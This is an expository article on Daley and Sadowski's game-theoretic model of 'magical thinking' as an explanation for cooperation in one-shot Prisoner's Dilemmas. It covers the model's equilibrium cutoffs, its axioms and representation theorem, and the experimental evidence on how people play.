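# Daley and Sadowski's model of magical thinking and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

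## How a belief in matching choices produces cooperation

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with these payoffs in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker created the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

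In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma played for dollars, each player gets $8 if both cooperate and $4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $9 and the cooperator $3. Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the opponent does, so a player who wants money has no need to predict the opponent's choice. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. When the same two people play many rounds, cooperation is easier to explain because each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. That explanation does not apply to a one-shot game against an anonymous stranger, yet people still cooperate. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that this happens even in carefully controlled experiments where defecting would have earned participants real money.

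In *Magical thinking* (2017), Daley and Sadowski explain cooperation through players' beliefs, whereas some other explanations give players kinder motives. Their players are selfish but act as if choosing an action made the opponent more likely to choose it too. The idea appeared in two earlier working versions. *Foundations for Cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) already had the model's central device, a number for each player that measures how strongly he thinks this way. *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking* (2014) put more weight on other two-player, two-action games and discussed related ideas in psychology and philosophy at greater length.

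The term "magical thinking" comes from psychology. In 1975 Ellen Langer coined "illusion of control" for people acting as though their choices could sway a chance event. Daley and Sadowski, citing Langer, give the example that people bet more on a coin about to be flipped than on one that has already landed out of sight. The chances are the same, but only the first coin has an outcome that people could still imagine influencing. In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it back, while those who had been given one wanted $1.96, as Clark and Wohl (2021) recount in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*.

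Later work has found less support for this effect. Clark and Wohl describe 17 preregistered experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, with more than 10,000 participants, in which the act of choosing had very little effect. A minority rated the box they had chosen as likelier to hold a prize, but they had favored that box before choosing it. The coin and ticket examples are therefore more useful as illustrations than as evidence, and the case for the model has to rest on how people play against other people. The idea is perhaps more familiar in that setting. Daley and Sadowski mention the person who recycles or volunteers because, if he did not, he could hardly believe that others were doing it.

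Philosophers have argued over a closely related idea. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge it by what one should expect given that one does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, but doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Daley and Sadowski mention the debate over whether it can be rational to act on such evidence, but don't join it. They treat magical thinking as a mistake and ask how people who make it would play.

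### The belief rule

It helps to strip the game down first. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, changes no decision in the model, so one can rescale any Prisoner's Dilemma until mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Two numbers remain. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is x, and the gain from defecting on a defector is y. Both are positive. A player's own payoffs are then:

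| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −y |
| Player defects | 1 + x | 0 |

In the dollar game above, mutual cooperation is worth $4 more than mutual defection, and a player gains $1 by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects. Dividing each $1 gain by $4 gives the game (1/4, 1/4). The first number, x, measures the motive to exploit someone who cooperates, and the second, y, measures the motive to protect oneself against someone who defects.

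Each player has a degree of magical thinking, α, between 0 and 1. He believes that his opponent will match his choice with probability α and will choose independently with probability 1 − α. An independent opponent plays as the population does, and P is the probability that such an opponent defects.

A magical thinker's estimate of how likely the opponent is to cooperate depends on his own choice, unlike an ordinary player's. He expects cooperation with probability α + (1 − α)(1 − P) if he cooperates and (1 − α)(1 − P) if he defects, where P is the share of the population he thinks defects. The two estimates differ by α. For example, someone with α = 0.3 who thinks that half the population defects puts the chance of meeting a cooperator at 65% if he cooperates and 35% if he defects.

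A player's belief about what the opponent will do depends on the action the player chooses, not on the reasoning behind it. A player who privately tossed a coin to decide would still expect the opponent to lean toward whichever action came up. Daley and Sadowski grant that people could hold many kinds of magical beliefs about their influence on others, but regard matching as the natural place to start. They consider only symmetric games, where both players face the same choice and "the same action" has a clear meaning.

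The expected payoffs of cooperating (c) and defecting (d) follow directly:

V(c) = α · 1 + (1 − α)[(1 − P) · 1 − P · y]

V(d) = α · 0 + (1 − α)[(1 − P)(1 + x) + P · 0]

Subtracting the second from the first gives

V(c) − V(d) = α − (1 − α)[(1 − P)x + Py].

The first term is what a defector expects to lose. With probability α the opponent would have matched him, and he has thrown away a mutual cooperation worth 1. The second term is what he expects to gain, which is x against an independent cooperator and y against an independent defector. He cooperates if

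α/(1 − α) > (1 − P)x + Py.

The left side of the comparison is the odds, as the player sees them, that the opponent will match his choice. The right side is the average gain from defecting on an opponent he cannot influence. Neither side includes the opponent's welfare.

### Who cooperates and who defects

The right-hand side is the same for every player in a given game, because they all hold the same belief about how independent opponents behave. The left-hand side rises with α, so players cooperate if their degree of magical thinking is above some threshold and defect if it is below. Daley and Sadowski show that every symmetric equilibrium of the model has this form.

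A player with α = 0 is the player of standard game theory. His odds of a match are zero and the gain from defecting is positive, so he defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma, even though he knows that the population contains magical thinkers who may cooperate with him. Their presence lowers P, and therefore his chance of getting 0, but it gives him no reason to cooperate. A player with α = 1 is certain of being matched, so he sees a choice between payoffs of 1 and 0 and cooperates however large x and y are.

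P still needs to be pinned down. All players believe that everyone's α is an independent draw from the same distribution, F, where F(α) is the share of players with a degree of α or less. If everyone below a cutoff α* defects, an independent opponent defects with probability F(α*). In equilibrium the players' estimate of P agrees with this share, and a player exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two actions:

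α*/(1 − α*) = (1 − P)x + Py, with P = F(α*).

A solution always exists. Near α = 0, the left side is close to zero and the right side is close to x, which is positive. Near α = 1, the left side grows without limit while the right side approaches y. Both sides are continuous, so they must be equal at some α between 0 and 1. The cutoff is therefore never 0 or 1, and in every Prisoner's Dilemma the players expect some people to cooperate and some to defect.

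When x = y, the gain from defecting is x whether or not the opponent cooperates, so P drops out of the equation and α* = x/(1 + x). The distribution F still determines how many players lie above the cutoff, but it doesn't affect the cutoff itself, so a player does not need to consider the population when choosing.

Suppose F(α) = √α, so half the players have a degree below 0.25 and relatively few are strongly magical. In the game (1/4, 1/4), the cutoff is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. About 45% of players (√0.20) fall below it and defect, while about 55% cooperate.

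When the incentives rise to (4, 1), the cutoff solves α*/(1 − α*) = 4 − 3√α*, which gives α* ≈ 0.62. About 79% of players fall below the cutoff and defect, so cooperation drops to about 21%. The average gain from defecting on an independent opponent is then 0.21 × 4 + 0.79 × 1, or about 1.64, and a player at the cutoff also has odds of a match of about 1.64. A player with α = 0.4 has odds of 0.67, so he cooperates in the first game, where the odds only need to exceed 0.25, and defects in the second.

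These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to data. The square root makes the arithmetic easy, and a different F would give different shares. The game (4, 1) is also extreme because a defector and a cooperator together earn 4, while two cooperators together earn only 2. Some researchers, including Gächter and colleagues, exclude such games from their experiments, but Daley and Sadowski require only that x and y be positive.

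### When a game has more than one equilibrium

Whether the cutoff equation has only one solution depends on x and y. As the cutoff rises, more of the population defects, so the average gain from defecting moves from x toward y. If x is larger than y, this gain falls while the odds on the other side of the equation rise, so the two sides meet only once. If x is smaller than y, both sides rise with the cutoff and can meet several times.

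The players then in effect face a coordination problem. Suppose that x = 0.1 and y = 1, so that a player gains little by exploiting a cooperator but loses a lot by cooperating with a defector. Suppose also that nearly everyone has a degree of magical thinking between 0.2 and 0.3. If they all expect cooperation, the gain from defecting is close to 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.09, and nearly everyone cooperates. If they all expect defection, the gain is close to 1, the cutoff is about 0.5, and nearly everyone defects. Both outcomes are equilibria, and there is a third in between, with a cutoff between 0.2 and 0.3. Because there are several equilibria, knowing x, y and F is not enough to predict what these people do.

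The trouble comes from the cluster. So many players are making almost the same calculation that a small move in the cutoff changes P enormously. Daley and Sadowski exclude this with a limit on how steeply F may rise, which they call Condition S:

F′(α)/F(α) ≤ 1/(α − α²) for every α between 0 and 1.

The left side is the proportional rate at which F grows as α increases, and the right side is the proportional rate at which the odds of a match, α/(1 − α), grow. The condition therefore requires that F grow no faster, in proportion, than those odds. Daley and Sadowski prove that it holds exactly when every Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium cutoff.

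The limit takes this particular form because of games where x is almost zero, which are the hardest cases. In those games the cutoff equation is nearly α/(1 − α) = F(α)y, so a player of degree α is the cutoff type when y is about equal to the odds α/(1 − α) divided by F(α). If that ratio never falls as α rises, a game with positive x cannot have two different cutoffs. If it falls anywhere, some game with a very small x has several. A larger x only helps keep the cutoff unique, because the part of the gain that comes from exploiting cooperators shrinks as the cutoff rises.

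Between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the odds grow from 0.25 to about 0.43, a factor of 1.7, so Condition S allows F to grow by at most that factor. If 98% of players have a degree below 0.3, at least 57% must have a degree below 0.2. The condition therefore excludes a population in which nearly everyone is moderately magical to about the same extent. This is a significant restriction on what the players may believe about one another. The paper's representation theorem, which ties the model to observable choices, also covers only distributions that satisfy Condition S.

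Many distributions satisfy this condition, including Daley and Sadowski's family F(α) = α^(1/k), with k equal to 1 or more. At k = 1 every degree of magical thinking is equally common, and k = 2 gives the square root used above. As k grows, the population concentrates near α = 0, and its behavior gets arbitrarily close to the universal defection that standard theory predicts. At k = 10, only about 15% of players would cooperate even in the mild game (1/4, 1/4).

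### Facing a more magical population

Suppose players come to believe that others are more inclined to magical thinking, meaning that F(α) is lower at every α between 0 and 1. Overall cooperation then rises in every game. The effect on a player whose own α stays the same depends on whether x or y is larger.

Opponents who are more prone to magical thinking cooperate more often, so P, the probability that an opponent defects, falls. The average gain from defecting, (1 − P)x + Py, then moves toward x, the gain against a cooperator, and away from y, the gain against a defector. If x exceeds y, defecting becomes more attractive because there are more cooperators to exploit, and exploiting them brings the larger gain. The cutoff rises, and a player of fixed type defects in more of these games than before. If x is below y, defecting becomes less attractive because the main reason to defect was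 the fear of being the lone cooperator, which is now less likely. The cutoff falls, and he cooperates in more games. If x = y, his behavior does not change.

The table compares the square-root population with one in which magical thinking is stronger overall and every degree of it is equally common, F(α) = α. Both populations are illustrative and satisfy Condition S.

| Game (x, y) | Cutoff, F(α) = √α | Share cooperating | Cutoff, F(α) = α | Share cooperating |
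|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/4) | 0.20 | 55% | 0.20 | 80% |
| (4, 1) | 0.62 | 21% | 0.67 | 33% |
| (1, 4) | 0.79 | 11% | 0.77 | 23% |

A player with α = 0.64 cooperates in the game (4, 1) against the first population and defects against the second. A player with α = 0.78 defects in the game (1, 4) against the first population and cooperates against the second.

Cooperation rises in the middle row even though the cutoff goes up, because the cutoff goes up only when more people cooperate. If the share of defectors had stayed the same or grown, the gain from defecting and the cutoff would both have stayed the same or fallen. With fewer players at low degrees, fewer would then lie below the cutoff, so the share of defectors would have shrunk, which is a contradiction. The higher cutoff does lead some players near it to defect, which reduces the rise in cooperation but never cancels it.

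## The axioms, and how choices reveal a player's beliefs

An experimenter can observe whether a player cooperates or defects in each game, but not his degree of magical thinking or the distribution F that he has in mind. A representation theorem links choices to unobserved quantities like these by showing that the choices satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, if and only if a particular model can describe them. The classic examples concern one person choosing alone. For instance, a person's choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms if and only if he chooses as if he were maximizing the expected value of a utility function.

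In *What are axiomatizations good for?* (2019), Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues propose several ways that economists who only want to predict behavior can benefit from such theorems, even though the theorems are merely equivalence results. One benefit of Daley and Sadowski's axioms is that each describes a pattern an experimenter can look for in people's choices, whereas she can't observe a person's belief that their own choice sways a stranger. If people clearly break one of the axioms, the model is wrong about those people.

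### What the data are

The data consist of each player's preferred action in every possible Prisoner's Dilemma, played once against an anonymous opponent. His preferences sort the games into those where he strictly prefers to defect, strictly prefers to cooperate, or is indifferent. In their 2014 working version, Daley and Sadowski suggest a way to collect such data in a laboratory. Subjects state a preference for every game on a finite grid, and the experimenter matches them at random and draws one game to play for money. A subject who said he was indifferent in that game sets the probability with which the experimenter picks each action for him.

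Daley and Sadowski's axioms concern preferences over actions, which are what experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma record. Axioms for games usually concern preferences over outcomes, such as how much money each player gets. The other novelty is that one of the five axioms compares different players.

### Four axioms about a single player

Under the first axiom, Invariance to Positive Affine Transformations, rescaling a game does not change anybody's choice. Write a game as (r, p, x, y), where r is the payoff from mutual cooperation and p the payoff from mutual defection. If a player strictly prefers to defect in this game, he also strictly prefers to defect in (κ(r + ξ), κ(p + ξ), κx, κy), for any number ξ and any positive κ. The same goes for cooperation. A player therefore treats the dollar game exactly like the game (1/4, 1/4), and the remaining axioms need only mention x and y.

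This assumption is stronger than it looks, because someone who dislikes risk may play differently when the stakes are a thousand times larger. Daley and Sadowski grant that the axiom resembles risk neutrality. They suggest that people may treat uncertainty about another player's move differently from other uncertainty, for example about the weather. One can also interpret the payoffs as utilities that already reflect a person's attitude to risk.

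Continuity requires that a player who strictly prefers an action in the game (x, y) also strictly prefers it in every game close enough to (x, y). So if the payoffs change gradually and he goes from strictly preferring defection to strictly preferring cooperation, he must be indifferent in some game in between.

Under Monotonicity, stronger motives to defect never make a player more cooperative. If he is willing to defect in (x, y), he must strictly prefer to defect in any (x′, y′) with x′ ≥ x and y′ ≥ y, where at least one inequality is strict.

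Convexity requires that a player who strictly prefers to defect in both (x, y) and (x′, y′) also strictly prefer to defect in every game between them, (γx + (1 − γ)x′, γy + (1 − γ)y′) with γ between 0 and 1. The same holds for cooperation. Daley and Sadowski reason that a move from the first game to the second trades one motive for the other at some rate. If the whole move doesn't change his preference, going part of the way at the same rate shouldn't either. This axiom is plausible enough, but it is the least familiar of the four and the one that gives the model its particular form.

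Someone who defects in every game, as standard theory predicts, satisfies all four axioms.

### The axiom that compares players

The fifth axiom, Interplayer Sensitivity Comparison, applies to two players, one of whom starts to defect at lower incentives than the other. The player more prone to defect must respond more strongly to changes in x, relative to changes in y, than the other player does, when each is at the point where he switches between cooperating and defecting.

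The reason is that other players' behavior also depends on the incentives. A player who defects at low incentives is close to indifferent between cooperating and defecting when x and y are small. If everyone satisfies Monotonicity, more people cooperate in those games, so his opponent is likely to cooperate and he gives up mostly x by cooperating. A player who cooperates until the incentives to defect are high is close to indifferent in games where most people defect, so he gives up mostly y. Players who respond to what they actually give up by cooperating will therefore differ as the axiom requires. Daley and Sadowski also suggest, more loosely, that defecting often and caring a lot about exploiting cooperators might both be part of an aggressive disposition.

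The precise statement involves four games. Take two players, i and j, and two positive numbers, ε and δ. Let (x, y) and (x + ε, y − δ) both have a smaller first number and a smaller second number than either of the games (x′, y′) and (x′ + ε, y′ − δ). Suppose that

- i is willing to defect in (x, y),
- i is willing to cooperate in (x + ε, y − δ), and
- j is willing to cooperate in (x′, y′).

Then j must strictly prefer to cooperate in (x′ + ε, y′ − δ).

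For example, suppose Ann is indifferent in the games (0.1, 1.9) and (0.2, 1.8), so raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.1 cancel out for her. Ben cooperates at higher incentives and is indifferent in (0.3, 2.9). x should matter less to him than to Ann, so the same change should move him toward cooperation. The axiom therefore requires him to strictly prefer cooperating in (0.4, 2.8).

### The theorem

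Daley and Sadowski prove in Theorem 1 that the choices of any finite group of players satisfy the five axioms if and only if they match the model's predictions in every Prisoner's Dilemma for some degree α for each player and a single distribution F for the whole group. F must satisfy Condition S, which limits how steeply it may rise. Each player's α is unique, and so is the value of F at that α. Condition S leaves only one equilibrium cutoff per game, so nobody can make the model fit by looking at the choices first and then picking whichever equilibrium matches them in each game.

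It is easier to prove that the model implies the axioms. When a player of degree α is indifferent, he is himself the cutoff type, so he expects the share F(α) of independent opponents to defect. He expects this same share in every game where he is indifferent. The cutoff equation, α/(1 − α) = (1 − F(α))x + F(α)y, then has only x and y left to vary, and it describes a straight line:

y = α/((1 − α)F(α)) − x · (1 − F(α))/F(α).

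The player defects in the games above this indifference line and cooperates in those below it. The line slopes downward, so Continuity, Monotonicity and Convexity all hold. A player with a higher α has a flatter line, since F(α) is larger, and under Condition S his line meets the y-axis at least as high. The lines of players with different degrees therefore never cross where x and y are positive, and the gap between them widens to the right, which is enough to satisfy the fifth axiom.

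The proof of the other direction starts from one player's choices and assumes nothing about magical thinking. It assigns him α = 0 if he always defects and α = 1 if he always cooperates. Otherwise, by Continuity, there are games in which he is indifferent, and by Monotonicity these games form a falling curve, with defection above it and cooperation below. If the curve bent, there would be two games in which he makes the same choice and a game between them in which he makes the opposite choice. Convexity rules this out, so the curve is a straight line, y = int − slp · x.

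Two numbers, int and slp, now summarize everything this player does in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The model also describes a player with two numbers, α and F(α), and one can solve for them:

α = int/(1 + int + slp) and F(α) = 1/(1 + slp).

The slope of the player's line is the rate at which he trades x against y. In the model, he weights x by the share of independent opponents he expects to cooperate, and y by the share he expects to defect. A slope of 2 therefore means that he expects two cooperators for every defector, so F(α) is 1/3. The one game on his line where x = y reveals α, because the common value of x and y there equals his odds of a match, α/(1 − α), whatever he believes about the population.

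If these axioms hold, an experimenter can measure a player's parameters with very few questions. She can raise x and y together until he switches to defection, which gives her α, and then find one more switching point to get the slope.

### Can the players share one distribution?

Each player now has an α and a value of F at that α. In the model, one F must pass through all of these points. The table includes Ann and Ben from the earlier example, along with Carl and Dora.

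| Player | Indifference line | α | F(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | y = 2 − x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben | y = 3 − x/3 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Carl | y = 3 − 2x | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dora | y = 1.8 − 0.2x | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Ann's choices imply that half the population has a degree of 0.50 or less, and Ben's imply that three quarters have a degree of 0.69 or less. Ann and Ben are compatible because many distributions pass through both points and satisfy Condition S.

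Ann and Carl are not compatible, because no single distribution fits both players' choices. They have the same degree of magical thinking, and both are indifferent in the game (1, 1), but Ann's choices imply that F(0.50) is 1/2 and Carl's imply that it is 1/3. Carl acts as if he expects more cooperation than Ann does, so he is more eager to exploit it and less afraid that his opponent will defect. In the game (1.4, 0.4) he defects and she cooperates, while in (0.4, 1.9) he cooperates and she defects.

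The fifth axiom rules this out. Ann is indifferent in (0.1, 1.9) and (0.2, 1.8), and Carl is indifferent in (0.3, 2.4). The axiom requires Carl to cooperate in (0.4, 2.3), but his line has fallen to 2.2 at 0.4, so he defects. Taken alone, Carl's choices satisfy the first four axioms. He could share a distribution with Ben, but only just, because F would have to rise between their two points exactly as fast as Condition S allows.

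Dora's α and F(α) are both higher than Ann's, so a rising F can pass through both points. But as α rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the odds of a match grow by a factor of 1.5, while F would have to grow by a factor of 1.67, which is too steep for Condition S. Ann's and Dora's lines cross at (0.25, 1.75), and in that game the model would have two different cutoffs, one at each player's degree. The fifth axiom excludes this pair too. In the proof, it therefore ensures that F rises with α, but not too fast. Daley and Sadowski then fill the gaps between the players' points with a smooth curve.

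### What the choices leave open

If a group passes every test, the theorem establishes only that its members choose as if they believed their choices influence their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a private bonus for cooperating, a "warm glow," could lead Ann to the same choices without any magical belief. The bonus would have to be worth α/(1 − α) times the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For Ann, α/(1 − α) is 1, so in the dollar game the bonus would be worth $4. If she also expects the same shares of cooperators and defectors as before, she makes exactly the same choices. Daley and Sadowski find such a bonus odd, since it would have to grow with the difference between r and p but not depend on x or y at all. That is a reason to prefer their explanation, but it isn't part of the theorem. Each player's α is unique only if we assume that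 the model has the right form.

Philosophers have made the same point about the classic theorems for individual choice. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, observes that if a person's preferences can be described using probabilities, they can also be described using degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that such a theorem does not show that the probabilities constructed from a person's preferences are his actual degrees of belief.

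Even within the model, the choices of a finite group determine F at only a few points. If Ann and Ben are the only players, F(0.60) could lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.75. In the game (1.5, 1.5), where the cutoff is 0.60, we could say only that they expect between half and three quarters of independent opponents to defect. The choices also don't prove that Ann and Ben have the same distribution in mind. Ann's choices reveal what she believes about F at 0.50 but not at 0.69. The fifth axiom guarantees only that some common F would fit everyone's choices, not that everyone holds it.

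The beliefs may also be false. Players act as if they believed in the distribution F, but none of the five axioms requires F to match how people really behave. Ann could keep acting as if half the population defected in the games on her line when in fact 80% did.

### When the shared belief is accurate

In their *Supplement to “Magical thinking”* (2017), Daley and Sadowski work out which choices would show that F is correct. They replace the finite group with a continuum of players, which stands in for a very large and perfectly representative sample. This lets them compare the true share of players who defect in a game with the share that players expect. They can also allow for a sizable block of people who always defect, or always cooperate, which the smooth F of the main theorem rules out.

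Daley and Sadowski add two axioms. Axiom 6, Smooth Data, requires that no positive share of players have exactly the same pattern of choices, unless they always defect or always cooperate.

Axiom 7, Willingness to Pay for Own Cooperation, uses the true share of defectors, P̂(x, y), to calculate what cooperating really costs a player on average:

Q(x, y) = (1 − P̂(x, y))x + P̂(x, y)y.

For each player, Q must be the same in every game where he is indifferent. The idea is that whatever draws him to cooperate has a fixed strength, so the most he will give up to cooperate is fixed too.

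Ann is indifferent in both (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). If half the population actually defects in each game, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 on average in both, and she satisfies the axiom. If 80% defect, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1.3 on average in the first game and 0.7 in the second. Her average loss then differs between the games even though the temptation is the same, which shows that she has misjudged the population.

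Daley and Sadowski prove that Axioms 2 to 7 hold if and only if the model fits with F equal to the actual distribution of degrees. The first axiom is not needed because they consider only games on the standard scale. Axiom 7 makes F correct at every degree that somebody in the population has. Axiom 6 is necessary because a cluster of identical players would make the true distribution jump, but the model requires F to be continuous everywhere below α = 1. In Daley and Sadowski's view, a player who satisfies all of these axioms is right about how many people defect and wrong only in thinking that his opponent's choice may depend on his own.

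The supplement also extends Theorem 1 to games where defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating against a cooperator, but not necessarily against a defector. One example is hawk–dove, in which two aggressive players hurt each other. The extension requires the additional axiom that raising the payoff from mutual cooperation never makes a player switch from cooperating to defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first five axioms already imply this.

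### Starting from actions instead of outcomes

Economists usually use axioms differently in game theory. They start with axioms about one person's preferences over outcomes, or over lotteries with those outcomes as prizes, and derive a utility function. They then rewrite the game in terms of these utilities and assume an equilibrium concept to predict play. For example, economists had already analyzed games with a utility function that penalizes unequal payoffs, and in 2010 Kirsten Rohde gave axioms for it.

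This route depends on people having the same preferences when they choose alone as when they face an opponent. It also cannot test whether players are in equilibrium or share a common belief, because the theorist assumes both after applying the axioms. Daley and Sadowski derive both from choices in games, but only in the same "as if" sense as the rest of the model.

The usual approach also cannot explain cooperation in a game that is still a Prisoner's Dilemma when payoffs are measured in utilities that include all of a player's concern for others. Defecting in such a game gives the player more utility whatever his opponent does, so he should defect. An explanation based on altruism or a dislike of inequality therefore has to hold that people who cooperate are playing a game that is a Prisoner's Dilemma only in dollars. In Daley and Sadowski's model, players can cooperate even when the game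 is a Prisoner's Dilemma in utilities.

Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel's 2007 paper on reciprocity uses axioms about a player's preferences over his own strategies in a single game, given how everyone is expected to play. To observe these preferences, an experimenter would have to convince her subjects, for every possible mixture of strategies, that their opponents were using it. With Daley and Sadowski's approach, she only has to ask people how they would play, though in many different games.

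## What experiments support, and where rival explanations differ

A full test of the axioms would require each person's choices in many different games, but most experimenters have collected far less data. There is good evidence for Monotonicity, but only limited evidence for Convexity and the fifth axiom.

### Payoffs and cooperation

In an experiment by Charness and colleagues (2016), each subject played one Prisoner's Dilemma once, and the payoff from mutual cooperation differed between groups. Daley and Sadowski report that cooperation fell steadily from 60% in the game (1/4, 1/4) to 23% in (4, 1). Lowering the payoff from mutual cooperation in the dollar game from $8 to $5 would produce the same change in x and y. The illustrative square-root distribution gives 55% and 21% for these two games, but a close match at two points is weak evidence for the model because F is free to vary.

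Monotonicity is a claim about individuals, so it is better tested by having the same person play several games. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) had each participant play 11 one-shot games without learning any results in between. Only the payoff from mutual defection changed, and people cooperated less as it rose. Monotonicity requires this decline, because raising that payoff raises both x and y on the standard scale. Daley and Sadowski also cite a within-subject experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2001) in support of the axiom.

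Other experimenters have had people play the same game many times, with a new anonymous opponent each round. Cooperation often declines at first and then settles, for example at about 37% in the game (0.33, 0.11) and 10% in (2.33, 2.33). The ordering fits Monotonicity, but the model doesn't explain the decline. Daley and Sadowski suggest that players gradually lower their estimates of their own influence, since they don't have any. Players could also just be learning how the game works and how others play.

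As for the first axiom, multiplying the payoffs or adding a constant to them has little effect on cooperation at the stakes used in laboratory experiments. Continuity is hard to refute with any finite set of choices.

In 2017, Daley and Sadowski knew of no direct test of Convexity or the fifth axiom. They point to indirect evidence from an old index of how cooperative a game should be, which on the standard scale is 1/(1 + x + y). The best-supported indices of this kind increase with this one, so games with the same x + y should produce about the same amount of cooperation. This fits the model's prediction that indifference lines are straight and slope downward. But the index also implies that x and y matter equally in every game, whereas in the model their relative importance varies. If players' beliefs are accurate, x should matter 1.5 times as much as y in games where 60% cooperate, and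 only 0.3 times as much where 23% do. Gächter and colleagues note that several studies found different cooperation rates in games with the same index value. Cooperation therefore depends on something the index leaves out, though it may not be what the fifth axiom describes.

### Changing one motive at a time

Charness and colleagues changed x and y together, so their results can't show which motive mattered. Gächter and colleagues separated the two in experiments with 1,993 participants in total, varying the temptation to exploit a cooperator, the risk of cooperating with a defector, and the efficiency gain from mutual cooperation. On the standard scale, temptation affects only x, risk affects only y, and raising efficiency lowers both.

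In one study, students and online workers each played eight games without feedback. In both groups, cooperation fell with temptation and rose with efficiency, but it didn't vary systematically with risk. In another study, each online worker played one of the eight games, and only efficiency had a significant effect. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020), which reports an earlier experiment, found that temptation mattered most, partly because it made people expect less cooperation from their opponents. Risk again had no significant effect.

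The efficiency result fits the model well, since a magical thinker hopes to gain the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection by being matched. Many other theories predict it too. The missing effect of risk is harder to reconcile with the model, in which y should matter about as much as x to a player who expects half of independent opponents to defect. The effect of y could be negligible only if the players close to switching expected nearly everyone to cooperate. However, an insignificant effect need not be zero, and the evidence is mixed. A meta-analysis of 73 games by Friederike Mengel (2018) found that risk explained cooperation and temptation did not. When Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed her data using only games that met their stricter definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect.

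The fifth axiom is about how the relative weight of x and y differs between people. Researchers don't yet agree on the average weight, so testing the axiom would probably take many more games per person.

### Can people influence a choice that is already made?

Even if the axioms held perfectly, people might cooperate for some reason other than magical thinking. One way to test this is to let a player see his opponent's move before choosing his own. A selfish magical thinker should then defect, because he has nothing left to influence.

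Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that 37% of subjects cooperated when the players moved simultaneously. Only about 15% cooperated after seeing that the opponent had cooperated, and almost nobody did after seeing a defection. Many people seem to cooperate when they don't know the other player's move but would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. Reciprocity predicts that people would cooperate more, not less, after seeing an opponent cooperate. Magical thinking explains the drop from 37% to 15%, but the remaining 15% must have had another motive.

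The result may also depend on how people encounter the game. Daley and Sadowski cite evidence from Clark and Sefton (2001) that the pattern can reverse when people play the sequential game repeatedly with different opponents. They suggest that uninterrupted repetition brings reciprocity to mind. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, Prisoner's Dilemmas were only a small part of what each subject played. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the original finding a less reliable guide to how people reason in general.

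Morris and colleagues (1998) told players who moved first but not what the first mover chose. People cooperated more when moving first than when moving second. This makes sense if they feel able to influence a choice the opponent has yet to make, but not one already made. Models in which players care about each other's payoffs do not explain this difference, because the information and the payoffs are the same in both positions.

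Other researchers have studied this effect as "virtual observability," the idea that knowing someone has already moved feels a bit like having seen the move. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, tested a version adapted from "magical equilibrium," an unpublished solution concept by Lin and Palfrey. In this version, the first mover acts as if the second mover could see his choice and would respond in her own best interest. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, her best response is to defect whatever he does, so he would defect too. Daley and Sadowski's players instead expect the opponent to copy them, which can give them a reason to cooperate.

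Capra and colleagues had 108 participants play the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between $4 and $8. Both receive the lower claim, and then the lower claimant gets a $1 bonus and the higher claimant pays a $1 penalty. Each player wants to claim slightly less than the other, so standard theory predicts that both claim $4. A first mover should claim $8 if he expects the other player to undercut him whatever he does, or if he is sure of being copied. But first movers claimed less on average than second movers ($5.57 against $6.14), and more of them claimed the minimum (37% against 15%). The order of moves had no significant effect in a trust game, where one player invests money and the other decides how much to return.

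Capra and colleagues suggest that going first may make people think more strategically. But more strategic thinking should make first movers in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect more, whereas Morris and colleagues found that they cooperated more. The order of hidden moves can clearly affect behavior, but a belief in being copied explains only some of the results.

### Passive opponents and predictions

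Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) made the opponent passive, so that one player alone decided what both would receive. More people then chose the selfish option. Magical thinkers would be expected to do this, because they have no reason to give up money when the opponent makes no choice they could influence. The result counts against simple altruism, since an altruist can still help a passive opponent. It counts less clearly against reciprocity, because a passive opponent cannot be kind or unkind.

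In several studies that also asked people to predict their opponents' choices, defectors were more likely than cooperators to predict defection. The model implies this, because a player with α above zero thinks his opponent is more likely to cooperate if he does. But the pattern may also arise because people use their own choice as a clue to what similar people do. *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) describes Joanna Masel's argument that this is a reasonable shortcut when one knows little about a partner. It also uses Shafir and Tversky's term "quasi-magical thinking" for behaving as if one's choice had an influence without believing that it does.

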